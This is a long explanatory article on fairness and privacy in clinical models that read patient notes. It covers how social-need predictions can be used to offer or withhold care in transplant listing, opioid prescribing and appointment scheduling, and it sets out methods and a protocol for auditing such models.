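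Training on a wider mix of identifiers raised BERT's recall to at least 99.5% for every group. Recall stayed at 97.5% or more even when the mix left out the tested group, so the gap between groups seems to come mainly from narrow training data. Recall was about the same for men's and women's names. A program generated the fake identifiers from fixed lists, which are shorter for some languages than for others, so real names may be harder to find.

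Few hospitals could run this comparison on their real patients. Palacios and colleagues did not compare groups, because the details that would define the groups were among the identifiers they were removing. A hospital can avoid this problem as Zambare's team did, by putting invented names from several communities into its own notes and counting how many the software misses.

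## Whether the prediction offers help or withholds it

Even when a hospital extracts a social fact correctly and keeps it private, it can still harm the patient, depending on how staff use the prediction. Some models estimate who will struggle, so that staff can offer a lift, housing advice or a phone call. Others estimate how well a patient will do with a treatment or whether she will turn up for it, and hospitals can use those estimates to decide who gets a scarce treatment, bed or appointment. The same social problem that tends to raise a patient's priority for help therefore tends to lower her priority for treatment.

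### One field in two models

In line 4 of the invented note, the man with heart failure lives alone. An extraction program could turn that into the field "no caregiver at home". His cardiologists might one day consider him for a heart transplant, so the hospital could use the field in two models.

| | Model that predicts need | Model that predicts success |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | Who will struggle at home after discharge | Who will do well with a new heart |
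| Effect of "no caregiver at home" | Raises his priority | Lowers his priority |
| He may get | A nurse's visit | No place on the waiting list |
| Cost if the field is wrong | One unnecessary visit | A lost chance of a transplant |

The field is out of date. He now sleeps on his cousin's sofa, and nobody has asked whether the cousin could look after him.

A hospital could use the same model both to offer help and to withhold it. Suppose 100 patients need a new heart and 20 of them have no caregiver. Transplants would fail in 30% of those 20 and in 20% of the other 80. A hospital with 20 places in a home-nursing programme would give them all to the patients without caregivers. A hospital with 20 hearts that wanted as many successful transplants as possible would give those patients none, although 14 of the 20 would have done well. If home nursing cut their failure rate to 20%, the hospital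 would no longer have a reason to pass them over.

*Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* defines an algorithm as unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs. Developers can try to meet this definition with a model that predicts need, but not with one that predicts success, because it gives two men with equally weak hearts different scores if only one of them has a wife at home.

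Some predictions of success may still be justified, because there are too few organs and someone has to go without. *Social Support* (Appel, 2023) describes two camps among ethicists and clinicians. One wants each organ to go where it will save the most life. The other objects that having healthy relatives who can take months off work depends on money and luck.

### Liver transplants in San Francisco

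An American who needs a liver from a deceased donor must join a waiting list, and the transplant centre decides whom to put forward. Chen, Newton and colleagues (2026) explain in *A National Survey of Transplant Social Workers on Social Support Assessment* that federal rules require centres to assess whether each candidate has enough social support, but let each centre choose the method and threshold. The assessments are mostly free text, so analysing them is an obvious use for a language model.

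Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants*, used GPT-4 Turbo to extract 23 psychosocial factors from social workers' evaluation notes at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The final cohort had 3,704 adults whom UCSF evaluated between 2012 and 2023. Social workers and a transplant doctor labelled 101 notes by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs 86% of the time on average, ranging from 70% for the patient's insight into the disease to 98% for unstable housing.

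The team then estimated how each factor related to the selection committee's decision, holding the other factors constant.

| Factor | Change in the chance of listing |
|---|---|
| Liver cancer | +12 points |
| Good insight into the disease | +8 |
| More urgent medical need (one standard deviation) | +3 |
| Drug use other than alcohol | −5 |
| Unmanaged mental health problems | −6 |
| Past trauma | −7 |
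| Concerns about the main caregiver | −8 |
| Race unknown or undisclosed | −13 |
| Current alcohol use | −14 |

The committee has an obvious medical reason to worry about current drinking, since alcohol can damage the new liver too. Refusing a patient because of past trauma is harder to defend, and the patient can't change that past. But the figures don't prove that anyone on the committee counted trauma against a patient, because trauma often occurs together with other problems, and the 23 factors may not capture all of them.

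Robitschek and colleagues also report that psychosocial and social factors explained 42.6% of the racial disparity in listing for Asian patients, whom the committee listed more often than average. The method multiplies the difference in how common a factor is between two groups by the factor's link with listing. If 10% of one group and 20% of another still drank, and drinking went with a 14-point lower chance of listing, drinking would account for 1.4 points of the gap. Severe alcohol use was 69% less common among Asian patients than average, so it makes sense that social factors explain part of their advantage. Measures of liver health on their own explained 36.8% of the disparity, and all the factors together explained 94.6%.

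By contrast, the committee listed patients whose race was unknown or undisclosed much less often, and all the factors the team measured together explained only 10.8% of that gap.

### What a model trained on these decisions would learn

A model trained to predict listing would give lower scores to patients with past trauma or an undisclosed race, whatever the committee's reasons. Some of the 23 fields also record opinions, such as suspected dishonesty. The absence of suspected dishonesty was among the strongest predictors that a social worker would recommend the patient. In the sample that included patients with incomplete clinical data, social workers had recorded suspected dishonesty 40% more often than average for people of undisclosed race.

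Adding the social factors to clinical and demographic data raised the AUROC for predicting listing from 0.616 to 0.717. For predicting the social worker's own recommendation, it rose from 0.494 to 0.876, but that figure mostly reflects agreement between social workers' recommendations and their own notes. A simple word count reached 0.91, probably because some notes contain the recommendation itself.

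The tone of clinical notes may affect predictions, as well as the facts in them. In *Development of a natural language processing algorithm to extract social determinants*, Zaribafzadeh, Henson and colleagues (2025) searched 261,802 notes on 11,111 people referred to Duke University for a kidney or liver transplant. Negative sentiment in the notes was among the features most strongly linked to not getting on the transplant list. The sentiment may only reflect bad news about the patient's health, but a model trained on Duke's decisions would use it either way.

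No such model could learn whom a transplant would have helped, because nobody knows how the refused patients would have done with a new liver. The research behind the social criterion has the same gap. According to Chen and colleagues, studies of the questionnaires that centres use mostly follow people who received a transplant, and the evidence linking social support to survival is inconsistent. Appel considers the evidence good enough to show some value. Berry, Daniels and Ladin argue in *Should Lack of Social Support Prevent Access to Organ Transplantation?* that the evidence does not justify the criterion. A model trained on past listings can't settle this disagreement, however accurately it predicts the committee's decisions.

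In a follow-up study, *Higher Medical Urgency Is Associated With Greater Psychosocial Risk Tolerance*, Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues (2026) conclude that transplant staff accept more psychosocial risk when a patient is closer to death. They compared 2,959 patients listed for transplant by their MELD score, which rates how urgently someone needs a liver. Ten psychosocial factors were more common among the sicker patients. A history of not following treatment appeared in 7.8% of those with the lowest scores and 22.2% of those with the highest, and past trauma in 5.4% and 12.2%.

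This reading is plausible, but the comparison covers only people who got onto the list, so it doesn't show how many the committee refused at each level of urgency. The sickest candidates may have had more of these problems to begin with. If the team is right, a model that deducted the same number of points from everyone for missed treatment would be harsher than the committee on the patients with the least time left.

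### The same fields as a list of unmet needs

Robitschek and colleagues say they want to understand these decisions, not provide a tool that reproduces them. They read the 23 fields as showing where patients lack support. Women were 38% more likely than average to have no main caregiver. Hispanic patients had more mental health problems than average but less treatment for them, and Indigenous and Pacific Islander patients had transport problems more than twice as often as average. The researchers suggest paying caregivers, recording education sessions in several languages and pairing candidates with mentors. Their study was observational, so it can't show that any of these changes would get more people listed.

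Social workers already use information about a patient's social support both to offer help and to withhold it. In Chen and colleagues' survey of 141 transplant social workers, 97% said they help patients identify potential supporters. But most centres require at least one supporter, and 84% of respondents whose centre requires a support plan said they never make an exception. In *Why It is Important to Consider Social Support*, Maldonado (2019) defends assessing social support partly because it lets staff strengthen a weak network before the decision, but this defence holds only if the help arrives in time.

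Appel proposes that transplant evaluators keep assessing support as they do now, but that patients found to lack it get a paid caregiver instead of a refusal. He puts full-time home help and a health aide at $121,260 a year, about 14% of the average bill for a liver transplant and 7% of the bill for a heart transplant. He acknowledges that some patients would not accept a stranger as their caregiver.

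It is unclear how many people this would help. Ladin, Emerson and colleagues (2018), in *Excluding patients from transplant due to social support*, surveyed 551 staff at 202 centres, who estimated that 9.6% of the patients they evaluated were excluded because of inadequate support. Toiv, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Listed or Left Behind*, checked the records of one liver centre with a clearly defined rule and found that inadequate support was the only reason for 13 of 498 refusals, or under 2% of the 711 people evaluated. Patients with inadequate support still had much lower odds of listing, but most had other problems that a hired caregiver would not have solved.

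### Childhood abuse and pain relief

The Opioid Risk Tool was designed to guide care but has also been used to refuse it. It is a short questionnaire that patients fill in themselves, meant to help clinicians predict who might misuse opioids prescribed for chronic pain. Webster and Webster (2005), in *Predicting Aberrant Behaviors in Opioid-Treated Patients*, tested it on 185 new patients at a pain clinic in Salt Lake City. Sexual abuse before adolescence adds three points to a woman's score and none to a man's. A personal history of alcohol abuse also adds three points.

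A woman who discloses childhood abuse should get closer follow-up while she takes a risky drug such as an opioid. Lynn Webster, who developed the Opioid Risk Tool, wrote in *Another Look at the Opioid Risk Tool* of multiple accounts of women whose doctors instead refused them opioids because they had acknowledged childhood trauma. In *The Opioid Risk Tool Has Been Weaponized Against Pain Patients*, he called one such refusal "a terrible misapplication of the tool". These are patients' own reports, so they don't show how common the practice is.

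The abuse item wasn't needed either. In *Development of the Revised Opioid Risk Tool to Predict Opioid Use Disorder*, Cheatle, Compton and colleagues (2019) got similar results without it when they compared pain patients with and without opioid use disorder. The revised version on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, omits the item and treats men and women alike. The advice beside it is to respond to a high score with steps to reduce the risk. Yet the *Opioid Risk Tool* form from Humana, a large American insurer, still gives women three points for the abuse item, and that form cites a web page consulted in December 2025.

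A patient who hears about such refusals can leave the box blank. She would lose that choice if a program extracted information about the abuse from her therapist's notes.

Leaving psychosocial facts out of a score does not prevent punitive use. American pharmacists and prescribers see NarxCare, a commercial score based on records of dispensed drugs. Its maker, Bamboo Health, says its overdose score does not use data on mental health conditions. Webster told Pain News Network that NarxCare scores that are too high may lead to forced dose cuts or to doctors abandoning patients, which could make an overdose more likely.

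### Missed appointments

Models that predict who will miss an appointment mostly use scheduling and demographic data instead of notes, but they are the clearest example of one score with two uses. A clinic can phone the patients at high risk, or it can book someone else into the same slot. If it double-books two people who each miss half their appointments, both will turn up a quarter of the time, and a patient who attends has a 50% chance of sharing her slot.

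*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) used data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than others. Standard scheduling software would have made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. The researchers removed this gap at a similar cost by having the software minimise waiting for whichever racial group would wait longest. Methods that ignored race could not both remove the gap and keep the cost similar.

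UCSF faced this choice with a model from Epic, its record-software supplier, that included ethnicity, religion and financial class among its inputs. *Root of Some Health Disparities May be Buried in Technology* (Mace, 2021) reports that UCSF built a version without them that was about as accurate. It then decided not to use the score for booking, only for reminders, outreach and rides. Missed appointments fell by a mean of 9% in 12 departments, although there was no control group. Removing the sensitive inputs had not fully solved the problem, because a history of missed appointments may itself reflect poverty.

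Better evidence comes from MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system that serves many poor patients. Staff there phoned a random selection of patients with at least a 15% predicted risk of missing their appointment, and offered transport or a remote appointment to those who had trouble coming. Flagel's *Prediction without intervention* (2026) reports that 33% of the patients assigned to calls missed their appointment, compared with 36% of the others. Among Black patients the figures were 36% and 42%, so about 17 Black patients had to be on the call list for each extra kept appointment. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) gives a 36% reduction for Black patients, but that appears to be the rate of missed appointments among those assigned to calls. The relative reduction was about 14%.

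Flagel's review also covers three other trials, in which calling patients picked by a model cut missed appointments by a median of 39%. It finds very weak evidence that overbooking works. No trial has compared calling patients picked by a model with calling everyone, so the benefit may come from the calls themselves rather than the prediction. Flagel finds that health systems nevertheless use these models mainly to manage capacity. For example, *Development of an evidence-based model for predicting patient, provider, and appointment factors* describes a rural health system's model that can recommend up to two overbooked slots per clinician per day. Its inputs include ethnicity, language and ZIP code.

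*External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* reports that an existing model had an AUROC of only 0.58 among 92,457 primary care patients. Accuracy matters less if the clinic calls flagged patients than if it double-books their slots, because a patient flagged by mistake loses a minute to a call but gets a rushed appointment from double-booking.

Notes would add the reason a patient might miss an appointment, which scheduling data lack. A scheduler who sees that a patient has no car can offer a ride, while overbooking the slot requires only the probability of a missed appointment.

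### How a score drifts

UCSF deliberately changed the purpose of its score to benefit patients. A score can also come to be used against patients without anyone deciding that it should. For example, the man with heart failure might get a readmission score of 70%, which a nurse uses to arrange home visits. Months later, the score is still in his record, where a transplant team or a rehabilitation unit with one free bed sees "high risk" and could count it against him.

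The people who see the score may also have reasons to avoid risk. Marina Serper, who studies access to liver transplants, told Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that one bad outcome hurts a small transplant programme's quality figures more than a large one's. Small programmes are therefore less likely to take candidates they consider risky. Centres must also report on patients on the waiting list but not on those who never reach it, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if a score began to keep people off the list.

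Hospitals can reduce the risk that a score meant to offer help is later used to withhold it by storing the task instead of the score. "Arrange transport for clinic visits" is useful to the scheduler but gives little basis for judging whether the patient deserves a bed. Hospitals can also track what flagged patients receive and hide the score from teams that allocate treatment. Legal limits on reusing data for a new purpose may help too, if enforced.

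### When an offer of help brings surveillance

The distinction between offering help and withholding it depends on patients wanting the help, and some have good reason not to. A mother who sleeps on a cousin's sofa with a small child might welcome a housing adviser, but the nurse who offers one must also report suspected neglect. A model that flags her housing could therefore lead to a child-protection visit, whatever the developer intended. Suicide flags, nearly all of which are false alarms, raise a similar problem. A friendly call does little harm to people wrongly flagged, but a police visit could frighten them and discourage them from seeking care.

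*Access to and engagement with healthcare services among women*, a British enquiry, examined the records of women who had been involved with children's social care around the time of a pregnancy and later died. Reviewers found bias or stigma in 35 of 47 sets of case notes. Staff had written "non attender" and "poor historian", and had presented old behaviour as a current risk, as in "ex drug-abuser". The enquiry covered only women who died, so it can't show whether the wording affected their care. But a model that searched such notes for families in need would also pick up these labels.

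In *Cervical cancer screening barriers and facilitators from the perspectives of women*, women with histories of drug use and involvement with the criminal courts described how disclosing drug use had harmed them. One went to an emergency department with an abscess and told the doctor which drugs she used because she wanted help. She said he prescribed antibiotics but gave her nothing for the pain and offered no help with the drugs. Another had lied to clinicians about her drug use because she was in a court-supervised programme. Interviews like these give only the patient's side, but they explain why someone might prefer that software not look for her problems.

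The objection is strongest when the person offering help can also punish the patient or must report to someone who can, and much weaker when the help is something like a bus pass. A hospital can partly meet it by asking the patient before anyone acts on a flag, and by not recording a refusal as another sign of non-compliance. But keeping every flag out of care would also have a drawback. The British reviewers found that staff had sometimes grown complacent about giving these women proper support, so the women were scrutinized without being properly helped.

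## How to audit a model that reads notes

A hospital can test a model before anyone acts on its predictions. It needs several tests because a model can harm patients through a biased label, a proxy in the text, a clinician's insulting language or a memorised note, and no single test detects all of these. The table lists six methods in the order an auditor would normally use them.

| Method | Detects | Misses | Needs |
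|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup performance | Groups for which the model makes more mistakes | Bias in the label | Outcomes and group membership for many patients |
| Counterfactual test | Output that changes with a detail that should not matter | Proxies the auditor did not think to change | Notes to edit and many runs of the model |
| Probe | Information about race or class in the model's input, internal numbers or output | Whether the model uses that information | Group membership, and sometimes access to the internal numbers |
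| Ablation | Reliance on a section or phrase | The same information elsewhere in the record | Many runs, and ideally retraining |
| Looking inside the model | Associations that the model's explanations omit | How much they matter in ordinary use | The model's weights |
| Privacy test | Memorised notes and identifiable patients | Attackers who know more than the auditor assumed | Patients whose notes the developer kept out of training |

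### Comparing groups

Auditors commonly compare groups in three ways. The demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in the share of patients the model flags. For the equalised odds difference, auditors calculate that gap separately for patients with the outcome and patients without it, and report the larger. Calibration by group means that the scores match actual rates in each group, so that about 30% of a group's patients who score 30% have the outcome.

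These measures can disagree. Suppose a model predicts readmission and gives a score of 67% to everyone it flags and 5% to everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Readmitted | 300 | 100 |
| Readmitted patients the model flagged | 240 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Other patients the model flagged | 70 (10%) | 90 (10%) |
| All flagged patients | 310 (31%) | 170 (17%) |
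| Share of flagged patients who were readmitted | 77% | 47% |

The equalised odds difference is zero, so the model passes that test. The demographic parity difference is 14 points, which may be reasonable because Group A has three times as many readmissions. The model is poorly calibrated, since its 67% score is too low for flagged patients in Group A and much too high for those in Group B. The developer could correct the scores to 77% for Group A and 47% for Group B. But if the hospital then sent nurses only to patients who score above 60%, nobody in Group B would get a visit, and the equalised odds difference would rise to 80 points.

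An imperfect model usually can't be calibrated in each group and also miss cases at equal rates when the outcome is more common in one group, so the auditor has to choose. In *KAISEN*, an audit tool tested on invented data, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) base the choice on what staff do with the score. For readmission, they prioritize equal rates of missed cases, because a missed patient goes home without support. For death in hospital, they prioritize calibration, because doctors use the number itself when they talk to families about the aims of treatment. By the same reasoning, an auditor of a transplant model should look first at patients who would have done well but got a low score.

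*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison for models that predict type 2 diabetes from notes. The paper's most accurate model arranges the events in each note on a timeline. At a private US hospital, the model's flag rate was 12 percentage points lower for Hispanic patients than for other patients, and its sensitivity, the share of patients with later diabetes that it flagged, was 8 points lower. In MIMIC-IV, its flag rate was 34 points lower for Asian patients than for others, and its sensitivity was 37 points lower. Its AUROC for Asian patients was 50%, no better than guessing.

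Different rates of diabetes explain little of this, because the team matched patients with and without diabetes on age, sex and race. But the MIMIC-IV test set had only 147 patients with diabetes, and Asian patients were the smallest group, so the 37-point gap may depend on very few people. The team's description of the model as generally fairer than the alternatives is true of its accuracy in most groups, but not for Asian patients in MIMIC-IV.

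Anyone comparing published figures should also check how each paper defines its measures. Chaturvedi and Roy both use the abbreviation "EOD", but Chaturvedi's covers only the cases found, while Roy's also covers false alarms.

### When the label is biased

All three measures depend on the labels being correct. Suppose another 100 patients in Group B also became seriously ill but had no way to get to the hospital, so the hospital's records do not show them as readmitted. The model learned from the same records, in which patients without a car are seldom readmitted, and it flagged only 10 of these 100. The table counts those 10 among the 90 false alarms. The audit still shows a rate of 80% for both groups, but the model actually found only 90 of the 200 seriously ill patients in Group B, or 45%.

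*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) describes a real program in which an algorithm selected too few Black patients for extra care because they had cost less than equally ill White patients. Their costs were lower because they had poorer access to treatment. In medical imaging, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) compared a model's results using flawed labels with its results using expert-quality labels, and found that the flawed labels gave inaccurate estimates of the gaps between age groups.

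The best remedy is a second label that does not depend on access to care. For a readmission model, staff could phone a few hundred patients from each group after 30 days and ask what happened. The calls are slow to make, so the sample will be small and can miss real gaps between groups.

A performance gap between groups doesn't prove that a model is unfair. If one group's readmissions mostly follow an obvious crisis and another's build up slowly, a model will do better on the first group even if it treats similar patients alike. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data reflect real disparities. It recommends that auditors state their assumptions about what causes a gap and adjust for differences between the groups.

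### Changing one detail at a time

A counterfactual test needs no outcome data, so a hospital can run it before it has any results. The auditor edits a note, runs the model on both versions and compares the answers. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase at a time, such as a need for an interpreter or a lack of insurance, to an emergency case and leaves the symptoms, vital signs and examination unchanged. It is safer to compare an insured patient with an uninsured one than with a patient whose note doesn't mention insurance, because Zhang found that some topics changed a model's rating whatever the sentence said about them.

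An auditor can state a patient's race or suggest it with a cue such as a name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) states race and sex in one condition and gives only a name in the other. Each name is always compared with the same name from the reference group. For the cases they wrote themselves, the researchers picked the Hispanic and Asian names without checking which race readers associate with them. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and stated race, and found that the conclusions about bias depended on which cue the researchers used.

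These swaps leave other clues to the patient's race in the note. Suppose a note calls a patient Black once, mentions sickle cell disease and a Baptist chaplain, and describes her as "very difficult". Replacing "Black" with "White" leaves the other three clues. If the model's answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring race or responding to those clues. Adam and colleagues could predict race well from notes with no race words. An auditor should therefore also change ZIP codes, which affected Gemini's advice in Wong's test, and stigmatising phrases, which changed the recommendations of all nine models that Huang and colleagues tested.

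Language models can also give different answers to the same question. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in a clinical agent, a program in which a language model triages a patient, orders tests, reassesses, prescribes and writes up the case. The researchers ran the agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything. Decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If an audit finds that 9% of decisions change when the patient's race changes, all of those changes could be random variation.

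An auditor can also mistake a real effect for noise. Suppose a model sends a White patient to intensive care in 80% of runs and an otherwise identical Black patient in 90%. One run for each patient will give different results 26% of the time (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). Two runs for the White patient will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so an auditor who used that as the baseline would conclude that race had no effect.

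The direction of the changes shows the effect. In about 180 of 1,000 such cases, only the Black patient would go to intensive care, and in about 80, only the White patient would. Noise alone would make these two numbers about equal. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction. The test can still miss a model that favours Black patients in some cases and White patients in others.

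Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the noise in the main model. Setting the randomness setting to zero removed all of it in three of four models that ran on the team's own computer, but not in one that ran on a company's servers. A hospital should therefore measure the noise with the settings it will use on patients.

### Predicting race from what the model sees

A probe is a small model that the auditor trains to predict a protected attribute from the notes, the embeddings or the output. If the probe does better than chance, the material it was trained on contains a proxy for the attribute. An auditor should probe the output too, because it can reveal an attribute that it rarely states. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports that race could be predicted from hospital summaries written by language models, even though the summaries rarely mentioned it. This was still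 possible after the models' internal representations had been changed to reveal less about race.

A probe that successfully predicts race shows that information about race is present, but not that the prediction model uses it. Some of this information is unavoidable because a diagnosis that is more common in one group reveals something about race. A second probe that uses only the diagnoses gives a baseline, and the difference in performance between the two probes is what the rest of the note adds.

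A probe that finds no problem is weak evidence that the model has none. Roy and colleagues showed this with a different kind of probe, which replaces suspected proxies with values typical of a better-off group and measures how far the predictions move. With the right proxies, it correctly identified the cause of a gap in all 144 simulated datasets. When they gave it unrelated columns in 48 datasets where the model relied on a misleading proxy, it reported no material gap in 36 and wrongly attributed the gap to the labels in the other 12. Nothing in its output showed that it had failed. The risk is greater with notes, where nobody can list every proxy in advance, so an audit report should state which proxies the auditor tested.

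A simpler test uses no patient data. Chaturvedi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B only a patient's race, ethnicity or gender and asked about the risk of diabetes. The model sometimes rated Black, Hispanic and Asian patients as higher risk than White patients, in line with national figures. But its answers contradicted each other. In one, diabetes was most common among White Americans, and in another it was more common among Black and Hispanic Americans. A hospital should not rely on such a model to adjust risk by race.

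### Removing text and scoring again

Ablation means deleting part of the input, such as the word "non-compliant" or the whole social history, and running the model again. Averaging the changes in score over thousands of patients in each group shows which group's predictions depend most on that text.

Deleting text only at prediction time shows what the existing model relies on. Retraining without the text shows whether a new model would pick up the same information elsewhere, which is likely because clinicians copy so much text. If the auditor deletes the social history but "lives alone" also appears in twenty progress notes, the score may hardly change. An extraction program can help by finding every mention of a fact.

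Any deletion can also remove medical information. Anadria and colleagues describe a team that removed the words most strongly associated with gender, which included "he" and "she" but also "prostate", "hysterectomy" and "osteoporosis". Shortening a note may change the score by itself, so it is useful to compare the result with deleting the same number of randomly chosen words. The auditor should also count missed cases in each group, since missed deaths increased in Liu's study even though the overall score improved.

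An auditor can also add information. When Chaturvedi and colleagues told their language models each patient's demographic details, accuracy improved overall. The gender and racial gaps widened at the private hospital, but in MIMIC-IV the gender gap narrowed and the racial gaps shifted towards favouring Asian patients. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's ablation results.

### Looking inside the model

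A language model represents each word in a note as a list of a few thousand numbers, most of which contribute to many ideas at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to convert this list into a much longer one, almost all zeros, from which it can rebuild the original. The longer list had about 16,000 numbers in the study by Ahsan and Wallace. Each of these numbers, called a feature, tends to respond to one theme. An auditor can find the features that best predict race, read the passages that activate them most strongly, and then strengthen them or switch them off to see whether the model's answers change.

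This is how Ahsan and Wallace found a feature for Black patients that also responded to cocaine and incarceration. They had to read the passages and write new descriptions based on clinical text, because the public descriptions did not always fit hospital notes. For example, a public catalogue described one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacement.

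The method can detect associations that the model's explanations leave out, but it doesn't show which patients the model will favour. When Ahsan and Wallace asked whether patients should get pain medication, the smaller of their two models leaned towards treating Black patients and the larger one towards treating White patients. A single feature also captures only part of the information about race in a model. The feature in the smaller model separated Black from White patients with an AUROC of only 0.63. Results may not carry over to other models, as Ahsan and colleagues warn of their study, which used a single open model. The method also requires the model's weights, which the companies behind most leading models do not release.

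*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) uses a simpler method to test a 2019 model trained on MIMIC-III notes. ClinicalBERT learned by guessing hidden words, so an auditor can hide a word in a sentence, change the patient's race and sex, and see how the model's guesses change. Soetan did this with 98 sentences from real notes and eight combinations of race and sex. ClinicalBERT was less likely to guess "requested", "agreed" or "declined" for Black patients than for White men, although "requested" and "declined" were more common in notes on Black patients. Of the 32 statistically significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the notes. Soetan concludes that the model creates most of its bias itself, so more balanced training data would probably not be enough to remove it.

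That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The paper's tables list only 17 of the 32 differences, and the word frequencies seem to come from very little text. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of one occurrence in 2,100 words, and the rates for Black patients fit a sample of about 13,000 words. If that estimate is right, "agitated" appeared six times in the notes on Black patients, a rate of 4.62 per 10,000 words compared with 4.38 for White patients. One fewer occurrence would have put the rate below that for White patients and changed two of the 21 contradictions to agreements. The method is still a quick way to find associations worth testing in a model's predictions.

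### Testing what the model reveals about patients

Ronaghi and colleagues used a good test for memorisation when they extracted diagnoses from a model trained on family-practice notes. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, they chose 200 patients whose notes were in the training data and 200 whose notes were not, and matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. The extracted diagnoses are evidence of memorisation only if they are more accurate for the first group.

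In this study, 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes, so an auditor should count only passages unique to one patient. The test also requires the developer to set aside some patients' notes before training.

To test whether patients can be re-identified, the auditor gives an attacking program the scrubbed notes and the kind of patient list a real attacker might have, then counts the correct matches. Only someone who holds the original records can check the matches, so the hospital has to run this test itself. The report should state how many people were on the list, since the risk depends on that number.

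### Missing race fields and small groups

For most of these tests, the auditor needs to know which group each patient belongs to. In most of the 24 studies that Anadria and colleagues reviewed, the researchers did not report how the hospital had recorded patients' groups. Few studies covered characteristics other than sex, race and age, such as disability or mental illness.

Errors in recorded group membership usually make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a model finds 80% of cases in Group A and 60% in Group B, but a quarter of the patients recorded as Group B actually belong to Group A. The audit will find 65% for Group B (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 80), so a 20-point gap will look like 15. Software that estimates race from surname and address makes these errors. Anadria and colleagues point out that countries other than the US need similar tools.

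Leaving out patients whose race is missing can hide a gap. At the private hospital in Chaturvedi's study, the share of diabetes cases that the most accurate model found was 11 percentage points lower among patients of unknown race than among other patients, a larger gap than for Hispanic patients. An audit should therefore include patients of unknown race as a group.

Small groups are harder to audit. Roy and colleagues give a formula for the smallest gap that an audit will probably detect, based on the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest group. By this formula, detecting a 5-point gap in missed cases takes about 1,300 patients with the outcome in each group. With 45, the number MIMIC-III might have for Asian patients, the gap would have to be about 27 points, or 19 if the other group is very large. In their simulated data, the model's errors differed by 11 points between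 age groups, which was not significant for any disease. But the audit could not reliably detect age gaps below 33 points, so this result is not evidence that the model treated age groups equally.

Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still, but it can reveal wider gaps. In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) rebuilt two published models with data from All of Us, a large US research programme. For the model that predicts stroke, the share of strokes it correctly predicted differed by 1.8 percentage points between Black and White patients and by 3.2 points between men and women. Among the four groups that combine race and sex, the widest gap was 9.4 points.

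Part of this increase is inevitable. The rate for all Black patients is an average of the rates for Black men and Black women, so the widest gap among the four groups can't be smaller than the gap between the two races. Souligne and Subbian found that most of the gaps were no larger than they would expect if people had been assigned to groups at random. But their data on bleeding after antidepressants included only 183 Asian participants. At the average rate, nine or ten of them would have bled. A real gap in a group that small would be hard to distinguish from chance.

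Collecting more data about small groups puts their privacy at risk. A list of patients' disabilities or sexual orientation, made for an audit, can leak or end up in the model's input. Hospitals can limit the risk by telling patients why they are asking, storing the answers outside the health record and letting only the audit team link the two. They can also publish results only for groups above a minimum size. That protects patients who would be easy to identify, but it hides results for the groups auditors know least about.

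### Checks after staff start using the model

A model that passes an audit can become unfair later, for example when a clinic changes its note template or the supplier updates the language model. Roy and colleagues tested an alarm that detects such changes. It keeps a running total that grows whenever the gap in errors between patients with Medicaid or no insurance and those with private insurance is wider than usual, and it sounds when the total passes a limit. In 48 simulations, it detected 40 deteriorations, after an average of about 3,000 further patients. It also gave 27 false alarms, all in one of the three simulated populations. Seven of the eight missed deteriorations were in another. A stricter limit reduced the false alarms to 11 but missed two more deteriorations. Hospitals therefore need to set the limit using their own data.

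Outcomes take time to collect, and acting on the model's predictions can change them. If nurse visits prevent readmissions, flagged patients will return less often than the model predicted, and it will seem to overestimate their risk. The hospital should record who received a visit so that it can account for this. Counterfactual tests don't depend on outcomes, so staff can repeat them on the day a supplier changes the model.

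If an audit finds a gap between groups, the model needs another audit after the repair. Roy and colleagues tried two repairs in 48 simulations. Setting a separate cutoff for each group reduced the equalised odds difference every time, from 51 points to 22 on average. Recalibrating the scores for each group made them more accurate in 33 simulations but reduced the equalised odds difference in only 19. Separate cutoffs require the hospital to use each patient's group to make decisions, which may be unlawful.

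### A protocol for a hospital

1. Before training, write down what staff will do with the score, which mistake would hurt patients most and which measure captures that mistake. Keep some patients' notes out of the training data.
2. Check the label by phoning a sample of patients from each group and comparing their answers with the records.
3. List the groups, including patients of unknown race, and calculate the smallest gap the audit could detect in each. Where that gap is too large to be useful, report "cannot tell" instead of "no gap".
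4. Compare the model with and without notes on the hospital's own recent patients, and report the missed cases and false alarms in each group.
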